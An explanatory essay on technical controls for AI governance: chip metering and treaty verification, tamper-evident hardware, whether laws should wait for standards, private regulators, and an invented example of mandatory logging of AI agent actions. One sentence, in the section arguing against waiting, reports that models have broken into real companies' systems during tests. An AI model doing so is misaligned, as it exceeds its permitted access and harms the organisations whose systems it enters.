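If chip companies started work on metering in January 2027 and needed 18 months to four years, they would finish between mid-2028 and the start of 2031. Metered chips would need another four years to become common enough.

| Event | Early estimate | Late estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Companies finish developing meters | Mid-2028 | Start of 2031 |
| Metered chips are widespread | Mid-2032 | Start of 2035 |
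| Chipmaking becomes too dispersed to impose meters | About 2032 | About 2036 |

Ansari's estimate of when the opportunity to impose meters will end depends on how fast China builds its own industry and how well companies learn to train models across scattered computers. If the early estimates are right, the meters would become widespread just as the opportunity ended. A slow project could finish three years after the early date, or only a year before the late one.

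Bessent said in November that China's chipmakers were "probably many years behind", which would favour the later date. He also said China was ordering few Nvidia H200 chips because it was building up its own industry. If so, metered American chips would account for less and less of China's computing, and a treaty would need meters in Chinese chips too.

In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. If so, metering would become widespread at least four and a half years too late. The group could easily be wrong, and it shortened its forecasts sharply that month. But even if such AI arrived four years later than predicted, in 2031, metered chips would still not be widespread.

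Better AI might help engineers develop the meters faster. It would speed up chip replacement less, because that requires factories, deliveries and money. Even if AI eliminated the development time, the four-year rollout would still last until January 2031.

Controls attached to existing chips could arrive much sooner. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal for a US-China agreement, assumes that governments could develop the necessary verification technology in one to two years (*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, 2026). Work that began in January 2027 would then finish in 2028. That is still late by the group's own forecast, but about four years earlier than metering.

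Plan A also projects that 98.5% of chips would be tracked. The remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 of today's 20.2 million chips. If someone could hide that many and use them together, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in about ten days. Verification therefore depends on a thorough search for hidden chips, however good the controls on known data centres are.

### Building prototypes before the talks

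Ansari warns lawmakers against passing rules that depend on mechanisms that don't exist, and advises them to "fund the R&D, not to legislate the outcome prematurely". In the case of a treaty, governments could fund this research without waiting for their rivals, because it doesn't commit them to anything.

Engineers had built some early systems by late 2026. Amodo was developing a pilot that connects network taps to a rack of Nvidia H200s and repeats some of the computation to check it. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the controls. The team chooses what to test and publishes both its failures and its successes, so its results should be more convincing than a company's own demonstration.

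*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a design that also combines network taps with repeated computation. The design in a related paper from June 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, uses passive splitters to copy the light in a data centre's optical cables, so neither government has to trust a processor that the other built. The equipment need not be expensive. A demonstration device should cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

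The field is still small. In May 2026 a workshop on trustworthy evidence about AI systems attracted just over 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). A rack is also much easier to verify than a data centre with 100,000 chips and an operator who wants to cheat.

Research alone could produce the wrong tools. Amodo says it needs governments and companies to decide which claims matter most, because some of its tools can check only one kind of claim. A device that proves a data centre isn't training anything would be of little use under a treaty that allowed some training. Officials should therefore discuss the likely terms of an agreement while engineers develop the tools, even if formal talks are years away.

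### Starting with inspectors

Governments could also sign an agreement that relies on existing controls, then relax it as better ones become available. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen.

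A shutdown is easy to verify, because a chip without power can't train anything. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it a reliable last resort for any data centre that inspectors can reach. But a shutdown would cut off everyone who uses AI for ordinary work, so few governments would accept it except in an emergency.

The next step could be to let data centres run existing models but not train new ones. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) explains that this is probably easier to check than whether training stays within a limit. But she warns against putting all or most of the effort into it, because an agreement could allow some training only if that training could be checked. Companies would have a strong reason to oppose or leave an agreement that banned training completely.

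A less drastic first step would be to require companies to disclose how they use their compute. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes regular reports, checked by outside auditors, that show how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers. A company could then agree to reduce the share it uses to make models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which that share falls from 66% to 20%.

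They admit that basic reports would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They think stronger audits could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with a million chips could still misreport 60,000 of them, six times as many as in the hidden building that satellites might miss. That accuracy would be enough to show that a company had broadly changed its priorities, but not that it had stopped all dangerous research.

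### Making tampering visible

A treaty could come into force sooner if governments accepted tamper-evident controls, which reveal interference, instead of tamper-proof ones, which prevent it. Ansari recommends this standard and compares it to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which tries to detect when a country diverts nuclear material but can't physically stop it.

A state laboratory could probably defeat the protection on one AI chip, but a large training run needs thousands. Suppose a country has 100,000 declared chips and alters 10,000 of them to hide a run. Inspectors who examined 30 chips at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one altered chip. The run would take about 290 days, so inspections every few months should reveal it before it finished.

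This protection is weaker if the country alters all 100,000 chips, because the run would then take only about a month, and the country might finish the model and copy it before inspectors arrive. Random sampling is also useless against a back door that the factory builds into every chip, unless inspectors can compare a chip's physical layout with an approved design. Researchers don't yet know how to do that reliably.

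Tamper-evident controls would be a sensible choice for a first agreement. They are much easier to build than perfect controls, and their main weakness is the delay before tampering is discovered, which governments can shorten by inspecting more often.

### Political will

In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither step limits what anyone may build. At the November summit in Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

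Sceptics can reasonably say that better equipment would not have changed Trump's answer. Some of the equipment's designers partly agree. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya writes that governments currently prefer to accelerate AI and that nobody expects verification alone to change their minds. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online draft of his design, leaves out hidden data centres because the solutions seem more political than technical. The blogger Buteau points out that Plan A works only if leaders come to fear uncontrolled AI more than they want a national advantage.

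*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) counters that an agreement may be politically possible only if each country can check that the others comply. A leader who feared AI might still refuse to stop developing it if a rival could secretly continue. Both views can be true, since an agreement needs leaders who want it and controls they can rely on. The nuclear test ban also needed both, and good seismic monitoring was not enough to bring it into force.

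Still, a serious accident could within weeks persuade both governments to seek a limit, while engineers would need a year or more to build even the quickest of the missing controls. Prototypes funded beforehand could let governments keep some data centres running under inspection, instead of having to choose between shutting them down and trusting a rival.

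## Should rules wait for controls? Arguments and proposals

A government can pay for treaty-monitoring equipment years before it signs a treaty. Lawmakers writing domestic rules have a harder choice because people are already using the technology. Writers on AI policy disagree about whether to pass rules before the technical controls exist.

### The case for waiting

In early 2024, Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, argued in Hyperdimensional's *Science, Standards, Laws* that laws should wait for technical standards. He thought American lawmakers had the order backwards, because they wanted to punish developers for bad outcomes before anyone had defined a properly working AI model. He proposed starting with research, turning the results into technical standards, and only then passing laws requiring companies to follow them.

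Ball compares AI with cars. Federal standards describe safe brakes in detail, whereas no American law simply forbids making a car that kills people. For example, a vehicle rated at up to 10,000 pounds must be able to make five stops in a row from 60 miles per hour, each time slowing by at least 15 feet per second every second. If a car's brakes fail and a pedestrian dies, these standards help a court decide whether the manufacturer is to blame.

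Ball argued that nobody could write standards like these for AI because researchers did not know enough about how models work and fail. Without such standards, a badly written law might treat every misuse of a model as the developer's fault. For example, a swindler might ask ChatGPT to write a pitch to investors without saying in the request that the investment is a fraud. Ball thought it unreasonable to hold OpenAI responsible in that case, but a law that made developers liable for any harm might do so. He was writing about general laws on AI models, not narrow ones such as Tennessee's ban on using AI to clone a singer's voice.

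A duty that nobody can check also favours dishonest companies. Suppose that obeying a rule costs a company €2 million a year and the fine for breaking it is €15 million. If the authority catches only 5% of the companies that break the rule each year, a cheat can expect to pay €750,000 a year in fines, so cheating is cheaper. Obeying becomes the cheaper choice only if the chance of detection *p* is greater than the cost of compliance *C* divided by the fine *F*:

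p > C / F

In this example, the authority would have to catch more than 13% of cheats. Until it can, an honest company pays €2 million a year, while a dishonest rival can save that money and file the same paperwork. Even honest companies may concentrate on the paperwork, because inspectors have nothing else to check.

The formula also shows that a control can be useful even if it is far from perfect, because one that caught 20% of cheats would be enough here. Lawmakers could instead raise the fine above €40 million and leave detection at 5%, but a huge fine for breaking an unclear rule mostly frightens companies that want to comply. The legal scholars Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, expect small firms to suffer most from such uncertainty because they can't afford specialists to interpret the rule.

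Rules can also go out of date while lawmakers are writing them. The EU's first draft of the AI Act assumed each AI system had a particular use. As Mueller and Yoo recount, ChatGPT then gained 100 million users within two months, and lawmakers had to rework the draft to cover general-purpose AI. In California, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 months before the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched advanced Western models with much less training compute. Critics said the bill's compute threshold would have been obsolete before it took effect.

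In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) goes further than Ball, arguing that lawmakers should rarely pass special laws for new technology. He argues that the general law on injury, contracts and fraud can already deal with AI, while early statutes tend to lock in early designs and protect the large companies that help write them. A bad rule may also last a long time, because amending rules is so slow and legally risky that American agencies often avoid trying.

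In the inference survey, Ansari describes O'Keefe and Frazier's proposal to write the delay into the law. They expect AI to automate much of regulatory compliance, so lawmakers could use "automatability triggers", which bring a regulation into force only once automation has made compliance cheap enough.

### The case against waiting

The history of cars supports Ball less than he suggests. In 1916 New York's highest court held Buick liable for an accident involving a defective wheel, about half a century before the first federal safety standards. Congress passed a car safety law in September 1966 that ordered the government to issue those standards by the end of January 1967, and they followed within months. Ball could fairly reply that the government based the federal standards on existing ones, and that AI had nothing similar in 2024.

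American carmakers left the catalytic converter unused until after the 1970 exhaust limits, which undercuts the claim that delaying rules helps engineers finish their work. Those limits worked partly because a laboratory could measure the result. The need for measurement is a good reason not to force a technology when nobody can measure success, but it doesn't justify waiting in other cases.

Waiting for controls also lets the companies that must obey a rule delay it by building the control slowly or calling it unproven. Ball's answer was for the government to fund AI research, including computing power for researchers, and for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, to turn the results into standards.

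Public science would give companies less say over timing, but some controls have to be built into a company's own product. Google's cloud service already offers secure enclaves that can prove what software they are running. Ansari found that neither Google's Gemini service nor the other major model services in the survey offered customers this proof. The technology exists, but the companies have not decided to offer it with their models, and more research in a public laboratory would not change that.

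The wait could also be very long. Ball thought that robust standards would need significant breakthroughs in interpretability and alignment. Nearly three years later, Anthropic's interpretability team has turned away from seeking a complete account of how a model works, and the EU has finished one standard, on quality management. A general law that depended on the breakthroughs Ball described would still be on hold, even though models have already broken into real companies' systems during tests.

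Mueller and Yoo acknowledge this danger but reply that a premature standard may give only an illusion of safety. In the 1980s, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) designed a set of network standards called OSI before engineers had tried much of it. Many governments backed OSI, but it proved too complicated, and the internet's simpler protocols, which its engineers had tested in working systems, prevailed. The US government had a similar failure with the Clipper Chip, which was meant to let police read encrypted messages. Few people adopted it, a researcher found serious flaws, and the government abandoned it within a few years.

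In both cases, officials or committees chose a particular design too early. Lawmakers can avoid this mistake by requiring a result and letting companies choose the design, as Congress did with exhaust limits. Delay is also more harmful in security, because people are exposed to cyberattacks while they wait for protection, whereas they could wait for a better way to connect computers without much harm.

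Some laws need no technical control. Mueller and Yoo point out that an employer who uses AI to choose staff must still obey discrimination law, and that a company whose careless use of AI injures somebody can face a negligence claim. Opponents of waiting can cite this to argue that lawmakers already have plenty of tools, while Dickinson can cite it to argue that new statutes are mostly unnecessary.

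Dickinson's argument is convincing for fraud, where the victim knows about the loss and usually has some evidence. It is weaker for discrimination by software, which a rejected applicant can rarely prove without the company's records, and weakest for a catastrophe that no company could pay for. (Ball also admits that courts are slow and respond to harms that have plausibly happened already.)

On balance, lawmakers should wait to impose a detailed technical requirement until someone can test it, but they needn't delay the rest of the law. They can still ban a use outright, make companies keep records, or forbid an activity until its developer can show that it is safe. The last option is so restrictive that it makes sense only where the possible harm is severe.

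### Private standards

Mueller and Yoo would leave most of the technical detail to private organisations in which companies, academics and campaign groups agree on standards. Following a standard would be voluntary. Several standards could develop side by side, and companies would choose the one that worked best, much as Wi-Fi prevailed over Bluetooth for connecting devices to local networks. The government would police collusion, punish companies that falsely claimed to follow a standard, and threaten to regulate if the standards were too weak. Courts could treat compliance as evidence, though not proof, that a company had taken reasonable care.

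Mueller and Yoo defend this as a "second-best" system and describe several ways it could fail. A company benefits directly from a standard that lets its products work with other products, but it may gain nothing from one that makes its hiring software fairer, and could ignore it. Companies might also move to whichever organisation wrote the weakest standards. Mueller and Yoo expect public criticism and the threat of regulation to discourage this.

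The threat of regulation has to be believable. Mueller and Yoo mention the second Trump administration's hostility to federal agencies as a reason to prefer a system that needs little government, but that hostility also makes companies less afraid of new regulation. The Commerce Department did force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, but it published no criteria, so other companies couldn't tell which standard would have protected them from similar treatment.

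Industry could also dominate the committees. Consensus normally means that no important group keeps up a serious objection, but it does not require unanimity. In Mueller and Yoo's example, campaigners make up 15% of the participants and most of them object to a proposal. The other 85% could still declare a consensus after making a genuine effort to resolve the objections. Requiring consensus within each group would prevent this, but it would also let any group, including industry, block a standard.

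The AI Act is evidence against the view that private bodies are faster than governments. Parliament and the Council finished a law of more than a hundred articles before CEN and CENELEC finished a single standard for it. Mueller and Yoo could answer that better-designed organisations would do better, and they criticise some existing ones. ISO, for instance, charges 199 Swiss francs for its main standard on managing AI, and independent experts can take part only through national standards bodies.

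### Private regulators with public targets

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), object to leaving choices about values to technical committees. Engineers can decide how to build a steam boiler that won't explode, because everyone agrees on the aim, but how much discrimination risk to accept in hiring software is a political question. Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to answer it. At the time, Hadfield was a law professor affiliated with OpenAI and Clark worked at Anthropic, both companies that their proposal would regulate.

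Under their proposal, a government would set a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators that could show their methods met it. Every carmaker would have to hire one of these regulators but could switch to another. The regulators would compete on cost and convenience but not on leniency, because the government would check their results and could suspend or revoke the licence of any that missed the target.

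The main attraction is that private regulators would make money by inventing controls. A regulator might write software to detect risky driving in data from the cars, and a cheaper or less intrusive method would win it customers. The government would also supervise fewer organisations. In one of Hadfield and Clark's examples, it would oversee five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

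Hadfield and Clark admit, however, that two or three AI companies would be too few customers to support several competing regulators. Only a few companies develop frontier models, so the system would be least likely to work for these models, where the stakes are highest.

A private regulator may also be lenient to please its customers. Hadfield and Clark cite two cautionary cases of governments failing to supervise such intermediaries. Before the 2008 financial crisis, US credit-rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were largely free from liability for their mistakes. The aviation authority's oversight of safety work on the Boeing 737 MAX was badly underfunded before two of the planes crashed.

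The government also needs a target it can measure, and Mueller and Yoo doubt that many AI risks can be reduced to a number the way air pollution can. Rare disasters are especially hard to measure. Suppose one regulator's customers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another's have a 1 in 10,000 chance. Over ten years, the first group has a 99% chance of a clean record and the second a 99.9% chance. The government would probably see two clean records and renew both licences, although one group was ten times as dangerous. To tell the two apart, it would have to judge the regulators' methods, which requires the technical knowledge that the proposal was meant to make less necessary.

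### Readiness ratings for draft rules

Lawmakers need to know which controls exist, whoever writes the standards. Just as the Congressional Budget Office estimates what US bills will cost, a technical agency could attach a readiness rating to each duty in a draft law. The agency would identify the control that the duty depends on, how close that control is to use, and whom it works against. Lawmakers could then use the rating when wording the duty.

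| Readiness of the control | What the draft could do |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Apply the duty within months |
| Near-term | Set a fixed later date and a simpler duty until then |
| Requires R&D | Pay for the research and set a date for a review |
| Speculative | Leave the control out and use bans, liability or limits on the activity |

Companies that oppose a rule would have a reason to argue for a low rating, so the agency should publish its evidence and let outsiders challenge it. Ratings should also expire, because the products they are based on can be withdrawn. Ansari's rating for evaluation reports relied partly on an OpenAI platform that the company planned to shut down on 30 November 2026, less than three months after the survey appeared.

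The survey covers twenty controls on models in use: six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. Ansari looked for each one in product documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and less closely in Amazon's. Ansari searched by keyword because Amazon's guide alone runs to about 4,800 pages. The scale and cautious approach were the same as in the hardware survey.

Ansari then considered who might try to defeat each control: the model's developer, the company running it, a user or somebody fine-tuning it, any of whom could have low, medium or high capability. Thirteen of the 20 controls were adequate against users with little skill, six against moderately capable users and three against the most capable, such as intelligence services. A draft law that described a control only as "currently deployable" would hide this difference.

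Five of the controls were not ready:

| Control | Rating | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting requests by which parts of a model they activate | Near-term | Companies don't share the data |
| Proof that a model ran inside a secure enclave | Near-term | The enclaves exist, but major model services don't offer the proof |
| Mathematical proof that a particular model gave an answer | Requires R&D | Far too slow and expensive for frontier models |
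| Certificate tying each answer to its input and model | Requires R&D | Nobody has a production version |
| Measuring the energy used by each request | Speculative | No major provider offers it, and there is little research |

The rating for energy seems too low. Ansari writes that data centres already have the necessary meters and that companies have merely chosen not to share the data. The first control in the table is rated near-term for the same reason. Dividing a chip's energy use among the many requests it handles may take more work, but it is far from speculative. An agency that rated controls for lawmakers would need several raters to catch such inconsistencies.

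Ansari also asked who could make substantial use of each control. The table shows how many controls would be central to each actor's efforts, excluding those that would only help.

| Who acts | Central controls | Examples | Source of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| National regulator | 7 | Usage records, customer identity, output filters | Can give orders to companies in its territory |
| Group of governments | 5 | Enclave proofs, signed records of an AI agent's actions | Can agree on who certifies the evidence |
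| AI companies acting voluntarily | 1 | Access to a model's written reasoning | Can agree on a common practice without a law |
| Cloud platforms and marketplaces | 10 | Filters, limits on what agents may do | Handle every request that customers send through them |

A drafter can use this table to decide who should bear a duty. Cloud platforms have the most central controls because they can add their own safeguards to another company's model. For instance, when Google's cloud customers send images to Anthropic's models, Google checks the images for suspected child abuse material, in addition to Anthropic's own filtering. But a cloud platform can't control someone who runs an open-weight model at home.

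The survey also shows why the wording of a duty matters. All four companies offer output filters, but the filters work differently. Amazon sells one that customers can configure, while OpenAI offers a free one that customers have to call separately. A law that required "output filtering" without saying who had to switch it on might change very little.

Ansari assigned the ratings for opponents and actors alone, with no second rater, so the exact counts deserve less confidence than the general pattern.

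### Public money, sandboxes and reviews

Reuel and colleagues use "technical AI governance" to mean research into the technical tools that AI rules need. According to Ansari, they have mapped the field's open problems across the life of an AI system. Governments could fund this research, as the US funded seismology after the 1958 test-ban talks. Hadfield and Clark doubt that public employees would be good at inventing such tools, but a government can pay universities and companies to do it.

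Money would help most with the two controls that require R&D. It would do less for enclave proofs, which the companies could already offer. A government could encourage those by buying AI services only from companies that provide them. Research money can also be wasted if scientists can't get access to frontier models, or if no regulator plans to use what they build.

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product or a control under a regulator's supervision for a limited time. The EU's AI Act provides for sandboxes and protects participants from fines if they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, though they remain liable for any damage they cause. A sandbox can reveal practical problems, such as a log that slows a system down or records too much private information. But it is a poor test of whether a control can stop cheats, because companies that want to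 cheat are unlikely to volunteer. A regulator could make up for this by hiring experts to attack the control during the trial.

Scheduled reviews deal with the opposite problem, a rule that stays the same while the technology changes. Ansari points to the international rules against money laundering, under which banks report suspicious transactions. Governments have adjusted the reporting thresholds over time instead of fixing them permanently in legislation. But a review can be late, or the regulator can grant repeated extensions, as happened with exhaust limits. The law should therefore state what happens if nobody completes the review. If the stricter duty then begins automatically, companies gain nothing by delaying the review.

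### An illustration: logging what AI agents do

The law, dates and pass marks in this example are invented. Suppose that in January 2027 a national legislature wants companies to log every action of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as sending emails, editing files or buying goods. The log should let investigators reconstruct how an accident happened.

*Rate the control.* "Log every action" sounds like one duty, but it depends on several controls that are not equally ready.

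| What investigators need to know | Control | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Whose agent acted, and when | Customer identity and request records | Currently deployable |
| Whether the log is complete | A gateway that every action must pass through | Currently deployable on a company's own platform |
| Whether anyone changed an entry | A signature on each action | Currently deployable or near-term |
| Which model chose the action | A certificate for each output | Requires R&D |

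Signatures have two possible ratings because Ansari and the second rater disagreed. Ansari chose "currently deployable" because Anthropic and Google already sign parts of a model's reasoning, and Google also signs requests to use tools. But these signatures let the company's own systems check the record, and an outside inspector would need more than that. The second rater chose "near-term", which is safer for a law that relies on inspectors.

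*The duty should be one that companies can meet now.* From July 2027, any company that hosts agents must record the time, account, tool and result of each action that affects something outside the conversation. All actions must pass through a gateway that blocks them if the log stops working. The company must keep entries for 90 days. This is close to current practice, since Google keeps its abuse-monitoring records for 60 or 90 days and OpenAI normally keeps its own for 30.

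The log would leave out the conversations. Ansari warns that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and OpenAI lets some customers choose to have no data kept. Records of some actions, such as sending an email, would still reveal private information, so only investigators of a particular accident should see the full entries.

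The company would also send a hash of the log to an outside body each night. If anyone later changed an entry, the log would no longer match the hash. The company could still write a false entry to begin with, so the law needs a stricter duty later.

Inspectors could test for missing entries by opening ordinary accounts, having agents perform 1,000 harmless actions and checking the log for each one. If the company randomly failed to record 0.5% of actions, the inspectors would have a 99% chance of finding at least one gap.

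*The stricter duty should have a fixed date.* From January 2030, every entry must carry a signature that an outsider can check. That gives engineers three years, the upper end of Ansari's range for near-term controls. The authority must publish a test by January 2028 and run it by January 2029. In the test, a laboratory secretly alters or deletes 1,000 entries, and the checking software must detect at least 990 of the changes and raise at most ten false alarms per million genuine entries.

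If the software fails, the authority may postpone the duty once, for one year, and must publish the results. If the authority misses its own deadline, the duty still begins in January 2030. The law sets no date for certificates that identify the model, because they may need five to ten years of research. It funds that research and requires a review in 2030.

One proposal is to name who builds the control. A publicly funded laboratory writes a basic version of the signing and checking software and lets anyone use it. The authority tests this version, so companies can't get a postponement by building a bad one. A standards body agrees on a common format for the logs so that inspectors don't need a different tool for each company. The companies then install the software or something that passes the same test.

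*Name who certifies it.* The authority licenses several independent laboratories to check the companies' systems, assigns one to each company, and pays them from a levy on all the companies, so a laboratory can't attract customers by being lenient. This gives up the competition that Hadfield and Clark want, but few companies host agents on a large scale, so a real market might not develop anyway. The authority rechecks a sample of the certificates, and a laboratory that carelessly certifies a faulty system is liable for the damage.

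The law would still not cover agents that people run on their own computers with open-weight models, because those agents don't have to use any company's gateway. The legislature could require businesses that run such agents to keep logs, but inspectors would have no reliable way to tell whether the logs were complete. It could use liability instead. If a business's agent may have caused an accident and the business can't produce a log, the court could presume that it did unless the business proves otherwise.
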